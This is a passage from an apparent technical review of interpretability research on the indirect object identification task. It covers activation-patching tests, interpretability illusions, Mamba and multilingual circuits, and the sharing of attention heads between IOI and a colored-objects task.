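| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 12, 20 | 12 + 37 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 17, 27 | 24 + 38 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 4,096 | 8, 23 | 32 + 35 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 | 3,584 | 13, 33 | 64 + 79 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
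| Qwen2.5 | 5,120 | 24, 56 | 60 + 48 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On both sets of new prompts, keeping only the cores gave an AUC above 0.99, and flipping either core alone gave about 0.07 or less. Removing the cores worked less well. On the extraction prompts, the AUC without the cores was at most 0.55 in every model, but only because Schiffman chose the size of the cores to reach that value. The new prompts are the real test, and the three larger models still did clearly better than chance on them without their cores, so those cores must be incomplete.

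Removing other subspaces did much less damage. The table below shows the AUC on the original templates across the three GPT-2 models.

| Subspace removed at both sites | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Core | 0.52–0.55 |
| Directions of greatest variance, same size as the core | 0.70–0.92 |
| Average difference between the two kinds of prompt | 0.94–1.00 |
| Direction that separates the two names in the output | 0.98–1.00 |
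| Random subspace, same size as the core | 1.00 |

Schiffman removed only one dimension per site in the third and fourth rows, so comparing them with the core is not quite fair to them. The second row is the most informative, because the models did almost as well with only the directions of greatest variance as with the core (0.97 or more on the extraction prompts). Sufficiency is therefore easy to achieve, and the removal test is what distinguishes the core.

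Every pair of prompts contains one ABBA and one BABA sentence, so the cores describe a mixture of the two name orders. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses partly different signals for each order. A core with several dimensions can contain both sets of signals, so its success on both orders doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for each.

### Similarity between the cores

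Canonical correlation analysis can compare cores from two models. It finds a direction in each core such that the two models' states along these directions correlate as strongly as possible over the same prompts, then finds a second pair of directions, and so on. Schiffman applied this to the cores found at END alone, after subtracting the effects of the template and of task variables such as the right answer. The first three correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 over the 15 pairs of models. With the prompts shuffled, they were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23. The shuffled correlations are above zero because the method searches for the best match and always finds some agreement by chance.

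The result is suggestive, but with a correlation of 0.65, one model's state accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the other's, even along the best-matched direction. The same cores also failed the removal test. A stricter control would compare random subspaces of the same size. In the experiment with four states, random three-dimensional subspaces from different models had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. For IOI, Schiffman reports only the shuffled control, so other parts of the two streams might match just as well as the cores.

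### The link between S2 and END

The two-site cores allow a more interesting comparison. Schiffman modeled the step from S2 to END with a matrix A, and the step from END to the answer with a weighted sum:

ẑ_E = z̄_E + A(z_S − z̄_S)

m̂ = c · ẑ_E + d

Here z_S and z_E are the states of the S2 and END cores, a bar marks an average and a hat marks a prediction. The last line predicts m, the logit difference between the two names. Schiffman fitted everything on runs of the model without interventions. Given only the S2 core on new prompts, these equations predicted the model's choice of name 95% to 100% of the time.

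Schiffman then replaced the S2 core with its state from the other prompt in the pair and let the model continue. In the six models, A predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the END core. A matrix fitted on shuffled pairs predicted almost none of it.

To test whether models share this link, Schiffman used one model's matrix in another. For example, a linear map translates GPT-2 small's S2 core into Qwen's coordinates, Qwen's matrix predicts the change at END, and a second map translates the prediction back. Schiffman fitted the maps on half of 652 prompt pairs and tested the predictions on the other half. Over all 30 combinations, another model's matrix predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for a model's own matrix. With shuffled translations, it predicted about 0%.

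Some of this is easy to predict because each swap reverses the answer and so moves the END core in a somewhat similar way. Schiffman's figures imply that a single fixed direction would account for about a quarter of the change. The borrowed matrices removed 49% of the remaining error, so they also captured how the change depends on the prompt. GPT-2 small did best with borrowed matrices, at 89%, but its END core has only two dimensions, so there is little to predict.

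This is good evidence that the models have similar information at the two sites, but weaker evidence that they transform the information from one site to the other in the same way. If two models both represent the names and the repetition linearly, a linear map can connect the two sites regardless of which heads lie between them.

Schiffman also found that the S2 core contains the identity of the repeated name and a general mark for whether the first or second name was repeated. Changing both reversed the answer in all six models (AUC below 0.03), while changing only one did not do so reliably. The two resemble the token and position signals that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, although in their experiments the position signal alone was enough to reverse the preference.

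### How a patch can open an unused pathway

All these interventions put the model into artificial states. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that changing a subspace can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

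Now suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the state for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The patch raises their sum from 1 to 5 and divides the increase evenly, so the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by using the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit. Patching either unit alone would have done nothing, although the combined patch appears to have found where the network stores its input.

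Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected. They trained a direction in the MLP to carry the position signal, so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name. They trained another in the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have already written their signal. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

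| Patched at END in layer 8 | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction doesn't show that the MLP has learned anything about IOI. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream hardly depended on its disconnected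 part, which here means the part that has no direct effect on the name mover heads' queries.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that the test also rejects good explanations. In the network with three units, the third unit carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of its direction eliminates 80% of the patch's effect. They also regard a direction that changes only about 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. The second objection is less convincing, because several components contribute to the position signal, and a component that halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

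Wu and colleagues also found a reason to look beyond single heads when they repeated the IOI experiment. A direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 changed about 48% of answers, but no direction within a single head changed any. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, mattered most, but together they changed fewer than 20%. A head that scores 0% may still contribute, because its effect may be too small to change the answer by itself.

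### Whether the 2026 tests avoid this problem

Testing on new prompts does not rule out the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's MLP direction still worked on new names and templates.

Schiffman cites their warning and relies on ablations to address it, but a misleading direction can pass ablation tests too. The one in the three-unit network passes all three of Schiffman's tests. Keeping only that direction gives hidden values of (x/2, x/2, 0) and the correct output, x. Removing it gives (x/2, −x/2, x) and an output of 0. Flipping it gives (0, −x, x) and an output of −x.

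The way Schiffman finds the cores protects them better. In the small network, the hidden state varies only along (1, 0, 1), so the extraction would return that direction and leave out the dormant unit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda instead trained their direction to change the answer, which rewards any pathway that changes it. The cores are also in the residual stream, where Makelov, Lange and Nanda recommend looking because every update at a token has to pass through it. In GPT-2 small, the END core is at the same place where their trained direction passed the test.

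This protection is incomplete, since a direction in a real model can be mostly dormant and still vary a little. The S2 site is also less of a bottleneck than END, because heads in layers before the core's can read from S2.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push models into states outside their normal range. This is often harmless, but in one constructed example, adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision only by activating an otherwise inactive unit. When they moved the state back into the normal range, the intervention no longer changed the decision. Schiffman acknowledges that passing the tests doesn't mean the model stays in its normal range, and flipping a core can easily take it outside.

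Replacing the S2 core with its state from the paired prompt is a safer intervention because the new values at least occur naturally. The END core then changed mostly as predicted from ordinary runs, which would be surprising if the swap had activated an unrelated pathway. The cores probably avoid the specific problem found in the MLP, but 13% to 39% of the response remains unexplained. A further test should measure how far the altered states are from natural ones, as Grant and colleagues recommend.

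### Two attention heads trained only on IOI

All six models learned IOI as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) instead trained tiny transformers without MLPs only on a simplified version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker at which the model must give the answer. After "John, Mary, John", the right answer is "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

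A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters than before, it was always right. One head attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The other mainly raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. When the model adds their outputs, the contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel:

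(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The first head resembles a name mover head that copies both names, and the second excludes the repeated name. There can't be a chain from duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads to name mover heads, because heads in the same layer can't read each other's output.

Adhikari writes that the second head attends to the unrepeated name, but an average over many pairs of names could show this pattern even if the head never identifies that name. In a single layer, a name's attention score at the final marker depends only on the name and its position, not on which name was repeated. Other names affect how much attention it receives only because the total attention across all tokens is fixed. When a name that attracts a lot of attention appears twice, its two mentions split that attention, which could make the unrepeated name look favored on average.

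A model with two layers of one head each came closer to the GPT-2 design. Its first head gathers information about the earlier names at the repeated name's position, and its second head attends to that position from the final marker. When Adhikari removed the first layer's contribution to the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and removing its contribution to the keys lowered it by 27%.

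These models show that IOI does not require the GPT-2 circuit, but their version of the task is very easy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the models could handle an unseen pair of names. The names also always appear in the same positions. Adhikari did not test how long or varied the sentences could get before two heads were no longer enough.

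### A model without attention heads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a language model with no attention heads at all. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a hidden state:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, and Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. Each layer also has a convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. Information can move between tokens only through the state and the convolution.

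Mamba has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested it on prompts with three names. They considered two-name prompts too simple and found the results from them misleading. In one three-name prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac then give someone a necklace, so the answer is "Lucas". Mamba answered correctly about 96% of the time on their templates.

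Layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers blocked task information from moving between tokens in every layer, then restored this movement one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and every resulting set of layers included 39 and 15. Layer 0 also mattered, but in 82% of cases it only had to process tokens in place.

In layer 39, the convolution first shifts information about each name to the following token, for reasons the researchers don't know. The hidden state then carries it forward, and the layer writes the result at the last token. To test this, they subtracted the average representation of one name from the layer's input and added that of another, which changed the preferred answer more than 95% of the time. Like the constructed example of Grant and colleagues, the method adds an average difference, so it could in principle activate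 something that is normally inactive.

Layer 39 therefore acts like the name mover heads, bringing the right name to the end of the sentence. Mamba also seems to have a counterpart to the duplicate token heads. Representations from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were poor substitutes for those of the fourth and fifth names, which are repeats. The convolution can't explain the difference, because it reaches back only two tokens, and the context in that range is much the same for the third name as for the fifth. Some earlier layer must already have marked the repeats.

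Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not identify what that layer does or find an equivalent of the S-inhibition heads. Mamba may not need a separate step that steers attention away from the repeated names, since it could leave them out when it updates or reads the hidden state. The interchangeable representations could also mean that Mamba, unlike GPT-2 small, does not record the order of the first three names. However, the researchers note that other parts of the model might have corrected the wrong positions after each substitution.

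## The same task in other languages

Translating an IOI prompt changes nearly every token, but the task stays the same because one name still appears twice and the other is still the answer. A circuit should therefore keep working on the translation only if it depends on the repetition rather than on particular English words.

*The Same But Different* used ChatGPT to translate 15 sentence templates and the names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. The Chinese prompts put the object before the verb, so each prompt ends with "gave" and the recipient's name still comes next.

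### English and Chinese in one model

The researchers first tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. It ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese prompts.

They used information flow routes to see which heads were active. This method estimates each head's contribution to the residual stream and doesn't need a companion sentence. They ran 50 prompts in each language and counted how often each head's contribution exceeded a threshold. The English and Chinese counts correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an English past-tense task, and the correlation was 0.48. Changing the language therefore affected which heads were active less than changing the task did.

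The control also suggests that some heads are active in almost any prompt, and the researchers noticed that many heads shared by the two English tasks were active in Chinese IOI too. They don't report the correlation between two sets of English IOI prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between 0.72 and 1 comes from translation.

The researchers then used path patching in each language separately and tested the heads' roles as Wang and colleagues had. They found all the main classes of heads from the original circuit, and most heads had the same role in both languages. They describe the mechanism as nearly identical, but don't say how many heads the two circuits share. They also didn't measure the faithfulness of either circuit or run the English circuit on Chinese prompts.

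### Separate models for English and Chinese

BLOOM might use the same heads for both languages only because it learned them together. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same number of layers and heads. Heads in these two models can be compared by role but not by index.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM-distilled (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
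| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Copy suppression | none | 11.2 |

The roles appear in much the same order in both models. When the researchers ablated head 7.0 in the Chinese model, the name mover heads promoted both names instead of mainly the recipient's, as we would expect if 7.0 is an S-inhibition head.

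The last two rows show the main difference. Head 11.2 lowers the score of the repeated name using information that comes directly from the duplicate token heads, bypassing the S-inhibition head. This difference probably has little to do with Chinese, since the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on English text, also have copy suppression heads.

CPM-distilled is also worse at the task. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small. The right name was its top prediction overall in only 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2 small. This weaker performance could be one reason the researchers found fewer heads in its circuit.

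### A task that requires more in English

IOI poses the same problem in English and Chinese, but forming the past tense requires changing the verb only in English. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", an English speaker has to say "walked", while the Chinese version repeats the verb unchanged. The researchers tested 62 verbs, using Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct because BLOOM did poorly on the Chinese prompts.

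They found three kinds of components:

- **Copy heads (21.3, 21.4 and 21.13)** promote the verb in its various forms, along with related words. Both languages need them. Ablating them moved the right verb down the model's ranking of possible next words by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.
- **Past-tense heads (19.4 and 19.5)** promote past-tense words in general. Head 19.4 was often active in English but not in Chinese. Ablating both heads moved English present-tense verbs up by 83 places, while the right past-tense verbs stayed about where they were. The right Chinese verbs moved up by about five places.
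- **MLPs in the last few layers** seem to help with the change of form. Without them, the model preferred the past form to the present form in 47% of English prompts instead of 97%, which is no better than guessing. In Chinese, the right verb was the top prediction about as often as before (24% of prompts, compared with 25%).

The model thus seems to share the copying step between languages and add further steps for English. However, the search favored this result because the researchers could patch only in English. The Chinese verb is the same in both tenses, so they had no contrasting prompt in Chinese. The model also does poorly on the Chinese task, ranking the correct verb first in only a quarter of prompts. Ablation could still lower its performance, since ablating the copy heads had a large effect in Chinese, but ablating the late MLPs had almost none.

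Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied a similar contrast in 29 languages and six models. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject, as in Spanish "hablo" (I speak) and "hablas" (you speak). It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and English changes it only in the third person singular. The researchers patched each head's output between prompts with different pronouns, measured the effect on the correct verb form, and correlated the heads' scores between languages. Scores were much more similar between two languages with changing verbs than between one with and one without. Under a stricter measure that applies only to changing verbs, the average correlation was 0.59, so even these languages share only part of their circuits.

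The results for English are the most informative, because vocabulary and alphabet stay the same. In all six models, English resembled the languages whose verbs change with the pronoun more closely when the English verb also changed ("I speak", "he speaks") than when it did not ("I speak", "you speak"). This suggests that sharing depends on the operation a sentence requires and not just on its language. But when both pronouns take the same verb form, patching has little to restore, so the scores may be mostly noise, which would also lower the correlation.

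### Signals in four European languages

Franco and colleagues compared the signals between heads as well as the heads themselves. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders in each language. They used ACC++, which identifies the signals that make each head attend where it does, to trace a circuit for each prompt in both the multilingual mGPT and Gemma-2 2B.

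Most of the heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, as in BLOOM. Franco and colleagues found differences when they grouped the circuits by connection and direction. In mGPT, the circuits separated first by name order, with all four languages in each group, and then by language within each group. Swapping the two names in a sentence therefore tended to change the circuit more than translating the sentence did. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others.

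In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language, not by name order. So both models have signals that depend on the language, but the evidence for signals that follow the name order across languages is clear only in mGPT.

Changing the language also changes the wording, and a change of wording was enough to separate the circuits in Pythia-160M. Wording in general can't explain the new groups, because differently worded prompts in the same language were grouped with each other rather than with their translations. But some words occur in every prompt in a given language. The English prompts all end in "to", the French ones in "à" and the Portuguese ones in "para", and every Spanish prompt has "le" before the verb, which indicates that a recipient will follow. The name mover heads compute their queries at the last word, so a different preposition there could change the signals even if the rest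 of the processing were the same.

### Circuit distance and linguistic distance

If the groups reflect real differences between languages, related languages should have more similar circuits. To test this, Franco and colleagues paired prompts with the same name order and wording in two languages, averaged the Jaccard distance between the paired prompts' circuits, and compared the averages with two measures of linguistic distance.

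| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Syntactic distance compares features of grammar, such as whether articles come before the noun, and genetic distance compares membership in language families. Both come from a database that Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) describe in *URIEL+*. About 87% of the database's values are missing, and Franco and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates from similar languages. This probably matters less for four well-documented languages, but such distances can be unreliable. The previous version of the database put Croatian and Serbian further apart in syntax (0.71) than English and French (0.46). The new version gives Croatian and Serbian a distance of 0.

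The small sample is a bigger problem. Four languages form only six pairs, and with six independent points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These points aren't independent, since each language appears in three pairs. Three of the languages are Romance languages and the fourth is English, so much of the correlation could come from English differing from the other three. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. In Gemma-2 2B, they found no significant correlation with the four other distances they tried, such as differences in sounds or geography.

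A much larger sample shows a similar trend for a different task. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, looked for the 1% of units in the residual stream of a Gemma model that respond most differently to correct and incorrect verb agreement. Across 1,586 pairs of languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of these units. The overlap was 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none. This makes the trend in the IOI circuits more plausible, although this study compared units rather than signals between heads. In both studies, related languages also have many similar words, which could increase the overlap even if their grammar were not similar.

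### Shared heads with different signals

*The Same But Different* emphasizes a shared circuit, while Franco and colleagues emphasize language-specific signals. Both can be right, because a circuit can connect the same heads in two languages while some of the signals between them differ. For example, head A might send a signal to head B, and head B to head C, in both English and French. The signal from A to B might use the same direction in both languages, while the signal from B to C uses a different direction in each.

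| What the comparison counts | Shared | Found in either language | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Connections | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Connections with their directions | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Franco and colleagues' data would give one circuit if compared by heads and two partly overlapping circuits if compared by signals. Both results come from the same data, so the disagreement is not simply a result of using different models. The study did not include Chinese, however. English and Chinese share most of their heads in BLOOM, but their signals could differ more than those of the four European languages do.

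Shared heads can also send the same signal in two languages. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied verb agreement in English and Spanish. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, head 13.7 uses one direction in its output to encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and neurons in later MLPs use this information to choose the verb form. They found the direction in English sentences. When they added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences, the model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

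They found a similar head, 19.3, in Gemma-2 2B, the model in which the IOI circuits grouped by language. There the English direction weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb, and reversed it when the subject was plural. This is compatible with the IOI result, because ACC++ traces the signals that determine where heads attend, while the signal for singular or plural goes from a head to MLPs. The model could use language-specific signals to direct attention and a common signal for number.

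Comparing lists of directions also can't show whether a head that receives one language's signal could use the other's. A direct test would be to insert the S-inhibition heads' output on a Spanish prompt into the model's run on the English translation, with the names in the opposite order. If the name mover heads then copied the wrong name, as they do in GPT-2 small when the signal comes from an English sentence, that would show they can use the Spanish signal despite the differences in direction.

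## Naming the color of an object with the same heads

Merullo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task, whereas the earlier comparisons changed the wording, the language or the model. In their task, Colored Objects, the model reads a short list of objects and has to name the color of one of them. The prompt contains no people or giving, but as in indirect-object identification, the model has to pick one of several candidates in the text and copy it.

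### One prompt with three candidate colors

The task comes from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Merullo and colleagues simplified it so that every prompt has the same number of tokens. A prompt might read:

"Q: On the table, I see a green mug, a brown leash, and a red bowl. What color is the leash? A: Brown Q: On the table, there is a blue cup, a black plate, and a yellow pen. What color is the cup? A:"

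The right answer is "Blue". The solved example at the start indicates that the answer should be a color, and GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors in the second list. But it gave the right color in only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. The same model ranked the right name above the other name in every IOI prompt. In the companion prompts for path patching, the last question asks about a different object, such as the plate, so the logit difference compares "Blue" with "Black".

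Merullo and colleagues chose this task because they knew it from earlier work and had noticed that it requires choosing from a list, much like IOI. Their study can therefore show that two similar-looking tasks share heads but, as they acknowledge, it can't show how often a model reuses heads across tasks in general.

### From the question back to the color

The circuit for Colored Objects has three steps, like the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. Because the prompt contains no names, name mover heads are called mover heads here, and S-inhibition heads are called inhibition heads.

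| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads notice the second "John" | Duplicate token and induction heads notice the second "cup" |
| Steer the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from "John" | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 steer them toward the color of the cup |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mover heads copy "Blue" |

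Repetition determines the answer in both tasks. The model must avoid the repeated word in IOI, whereas the repeated word points to the answer in Colored Objects.

The mover heads attend from the final colon to the three colors and raise the scores of the colors they attend to. Head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 for 13%. Heads 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contribute. All five heads also copy names in IOI, where 18.5 is much more important.

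The new element is the content gatherer heads, which attend from the final colon to the question, mainly to "cup" and "color", and pass on which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colors. When they blocked it in three random heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object alone also reduced the model to guessing, but blocking attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the solved example already shows that the answer is a color.

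The content gatherer heads depend in turn on duplicate token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3, which attend from "cup" in the question to "cup" in the list or to the word after it.

GPT-2 processes "blue" before "cup", so a mover head can't select the right one of the three colors by its link to "cup". It has to select by position, for example the color of the first item. It is still unknown whether the content gatherer heads send a position. Patching position and content separately, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, would answer this.

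### Inhibition heads without a useful signal

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects but don't help. When Merullo and colleagues replaced their signal to the mover heads with the signal from a companion prompt, the logit difference rose by 1% to 3%, so the original signal was slightly harmful. The inhibition heads attend to the three colors in the second list and to the answer in the solved example ("Brown" in the prompt above). Steering the mover heads away from "Brown" makes sense, but the inhibition heads don't attend more to the wrong colors in the second list than to the right one.

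Surprisingly, the heads attend to colors, even though they respond to repetition in IOI and each of the three colors appears only once in the question. Either another signal can direct them, or they do more than detect repetition.

Head 19.1, which lowers the wrong name's score in IOI, contributes only about 1% of the logit difference here. It places most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle. It typically places less than 5% on the colors.

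### How 25 of 32 heads became 78%

To compare the two circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching. They report that 25 heads are in both circuits. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads are only in the circuit for Colored Objects:

25 / (25 + 3 + 1 + 3) = 25/32 = 0.78

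This is a Jaccard index. The IOI circuit has 29 heads by this count and the other circuit has 28, so the shared heads make up 86% of one and 89% of the other. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads and have an index of 0.04.

Merullo and colleagues call their figure a best effort because researchers have no well-defined criterion for deciding which heads belong to a circuit. They also say that their division into three steps made the comparison easier, and that another analysis could produce a different number. Their count also doesn't quite match the stated cutoff. Two percent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages would give at most 24 heads per task, not 28 or 29.

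The index depends on which heads are counted. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected published circuits to test whether AI agents could rediscover what each head does. Their later list for Colored Objects has 27 heads: 11 mover heads, nine duplicate token and induction heads, and seven content gatherer heads instead of three. If all the heads except the content gatherers are in the IOI circuit, and that circuit still has four heads that the Colored Objects circuit lacks, the index drops to 20/31, or 0.65.

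The index also gives every head the same weight, so head 19.1, which has the largest direct effect of any head in IOI, counts for no more than the least important induction head. The index is 0.78 because the two circuits use much the same heads to detect repetition and to copy words. Between these steps, entirely different heads steer the mover heads, and these heads distinguish "avoid the repeated word" from "find what the repeated word refers to".

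Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same role are interchangeable. They swapped weights between two heads, first the weights that determine where a head attends and then the weights that determine what it copies, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used these changes as distances between heads to calculate a silhouette score, which is positive if heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in the nearest other group. The published role groups scored 0.21 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 0.02 for Colored Objects. Random groups scored −0.28 on both tasks, so the published roles in Colored Objects fit better than random groups. However, heads with the same role in this circuit are hardly more interchangeable than heads with different roles.

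### Two tasks that should use different heads

As a baseline for the overlap, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two more tasks in GPT-2 medium. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the world capitals task, it completes "The capital of France is".

The greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which three are also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. The three shared with IOI are induction heads, which attend to the earlier year. The capitals circuit has 16 components. Four of them, all mover heads, are also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

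These shares aren't directly comparable with 78%, because their denominator is the size of one circuit instead of the number of components that appear in at least one of the two. They also include MLPs, which make up half or more of the components in the two new circuits. The searches for IOI and Colored Objects covered only attention heads, so no MLP could have been shared. The last two columns of the table remove both differences, assuming that the IOI circuit has 29 heads.

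| Task | Circuit | Shared with IOI | Share of all components | Share of heads | Jaccard index for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 28 heads | 25 | 89% | 89% | 0.78 |
| World capitals | 7 heads, 9 MLPs | 4 | 25% | 57% | 0.13 |
| Greater-than | 9 heads, 9 MLPs | 3 | 17% | 33% | 0.09 |

Colored Objects is still far closer to IOI than the other two tasks by every measure. But more than half of the heads in the world capitals circuit are also in the IOI circuit, even though the world capitals task requires the model to recall a fact rather than choose from a list. The Jaccard index for world capitals is low partly because its circuit has only seven heads and the IOI circuit has 29, so the index can't exceed 7/29, or 0.24.

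Mover heads therefore seem to carry information to the end of a prompt in many kinds of task, and induction heads are useful wherever text repeats. So finding both in two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm. The comparison also doesn't measure how much two searches for the same task would differ, a source of error that later studies found to be considerable.

### Forcing attention onto the wrong colors

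Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the model lacks only a good inhibition signal on Colored Objects, supplying one should improve its answers. To do so, they overrode the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head 19.1 at the final colon. In the example about the cup, they made each of these heads split its attention equally between "black" and "yellow". The rest of the model ran normally.

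| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. Some remaining errors have other causes. For example, mover head 19.15 responds too strongly to "brown" and sometimes copies it even from the solved example.

The result for the negative mover head alone is not very informative. This head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers is almost certain to help the model choose the right one.

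Most of the inhibition heads' effect has to pass through other heads. If they work as they do in IOI, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colors, and they did. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

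The heads that gained most were generally those that had the largest effect on the output before the change. The rank correlation between gain and original effect was 0.69, excluding the four altered heads. Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of the colors it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement.

### What the repair can establish

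For each prompt, the researchers marked two of the three candidate colors as wrong, which requires knowing the right one and gives it away. The experiment therefore skips the hardest part of the task, working out which color belongs to the cup. The jump to 93.7% doesn't show that GPT-2 medium can do this part.

The experiment shows that the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads in the same way when the candidates are colors instead of names, so the connection between them works in both tasks. It doesn't show that the model uses inhibition in Colored Objects. The unaltered model provides evidence against this, because its inhibition heads slightly lower the logit difference in that task, although they help in indirect object identification.

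Replacing any shared head in the list of 25 changes the answer on both tasks, so the model is using that head. The inhibition heads are not in the list because the model isn't using them productively, although the repair shows that it could. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the inhibition and mover heads form a unit that works regardless of the task. Their data better support the claim that the model can use this unit on both tasks than the claim that it does.

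More controls would strengthen the result. If the researchers forced the inhibition heads to attend to the right color, accuracy should fall below its original level. If they forced other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colors, the improvement should be much smaller. If the improvement weren't much smaller, it would come from the information they inserted rather than anything special about the inhibition heads.

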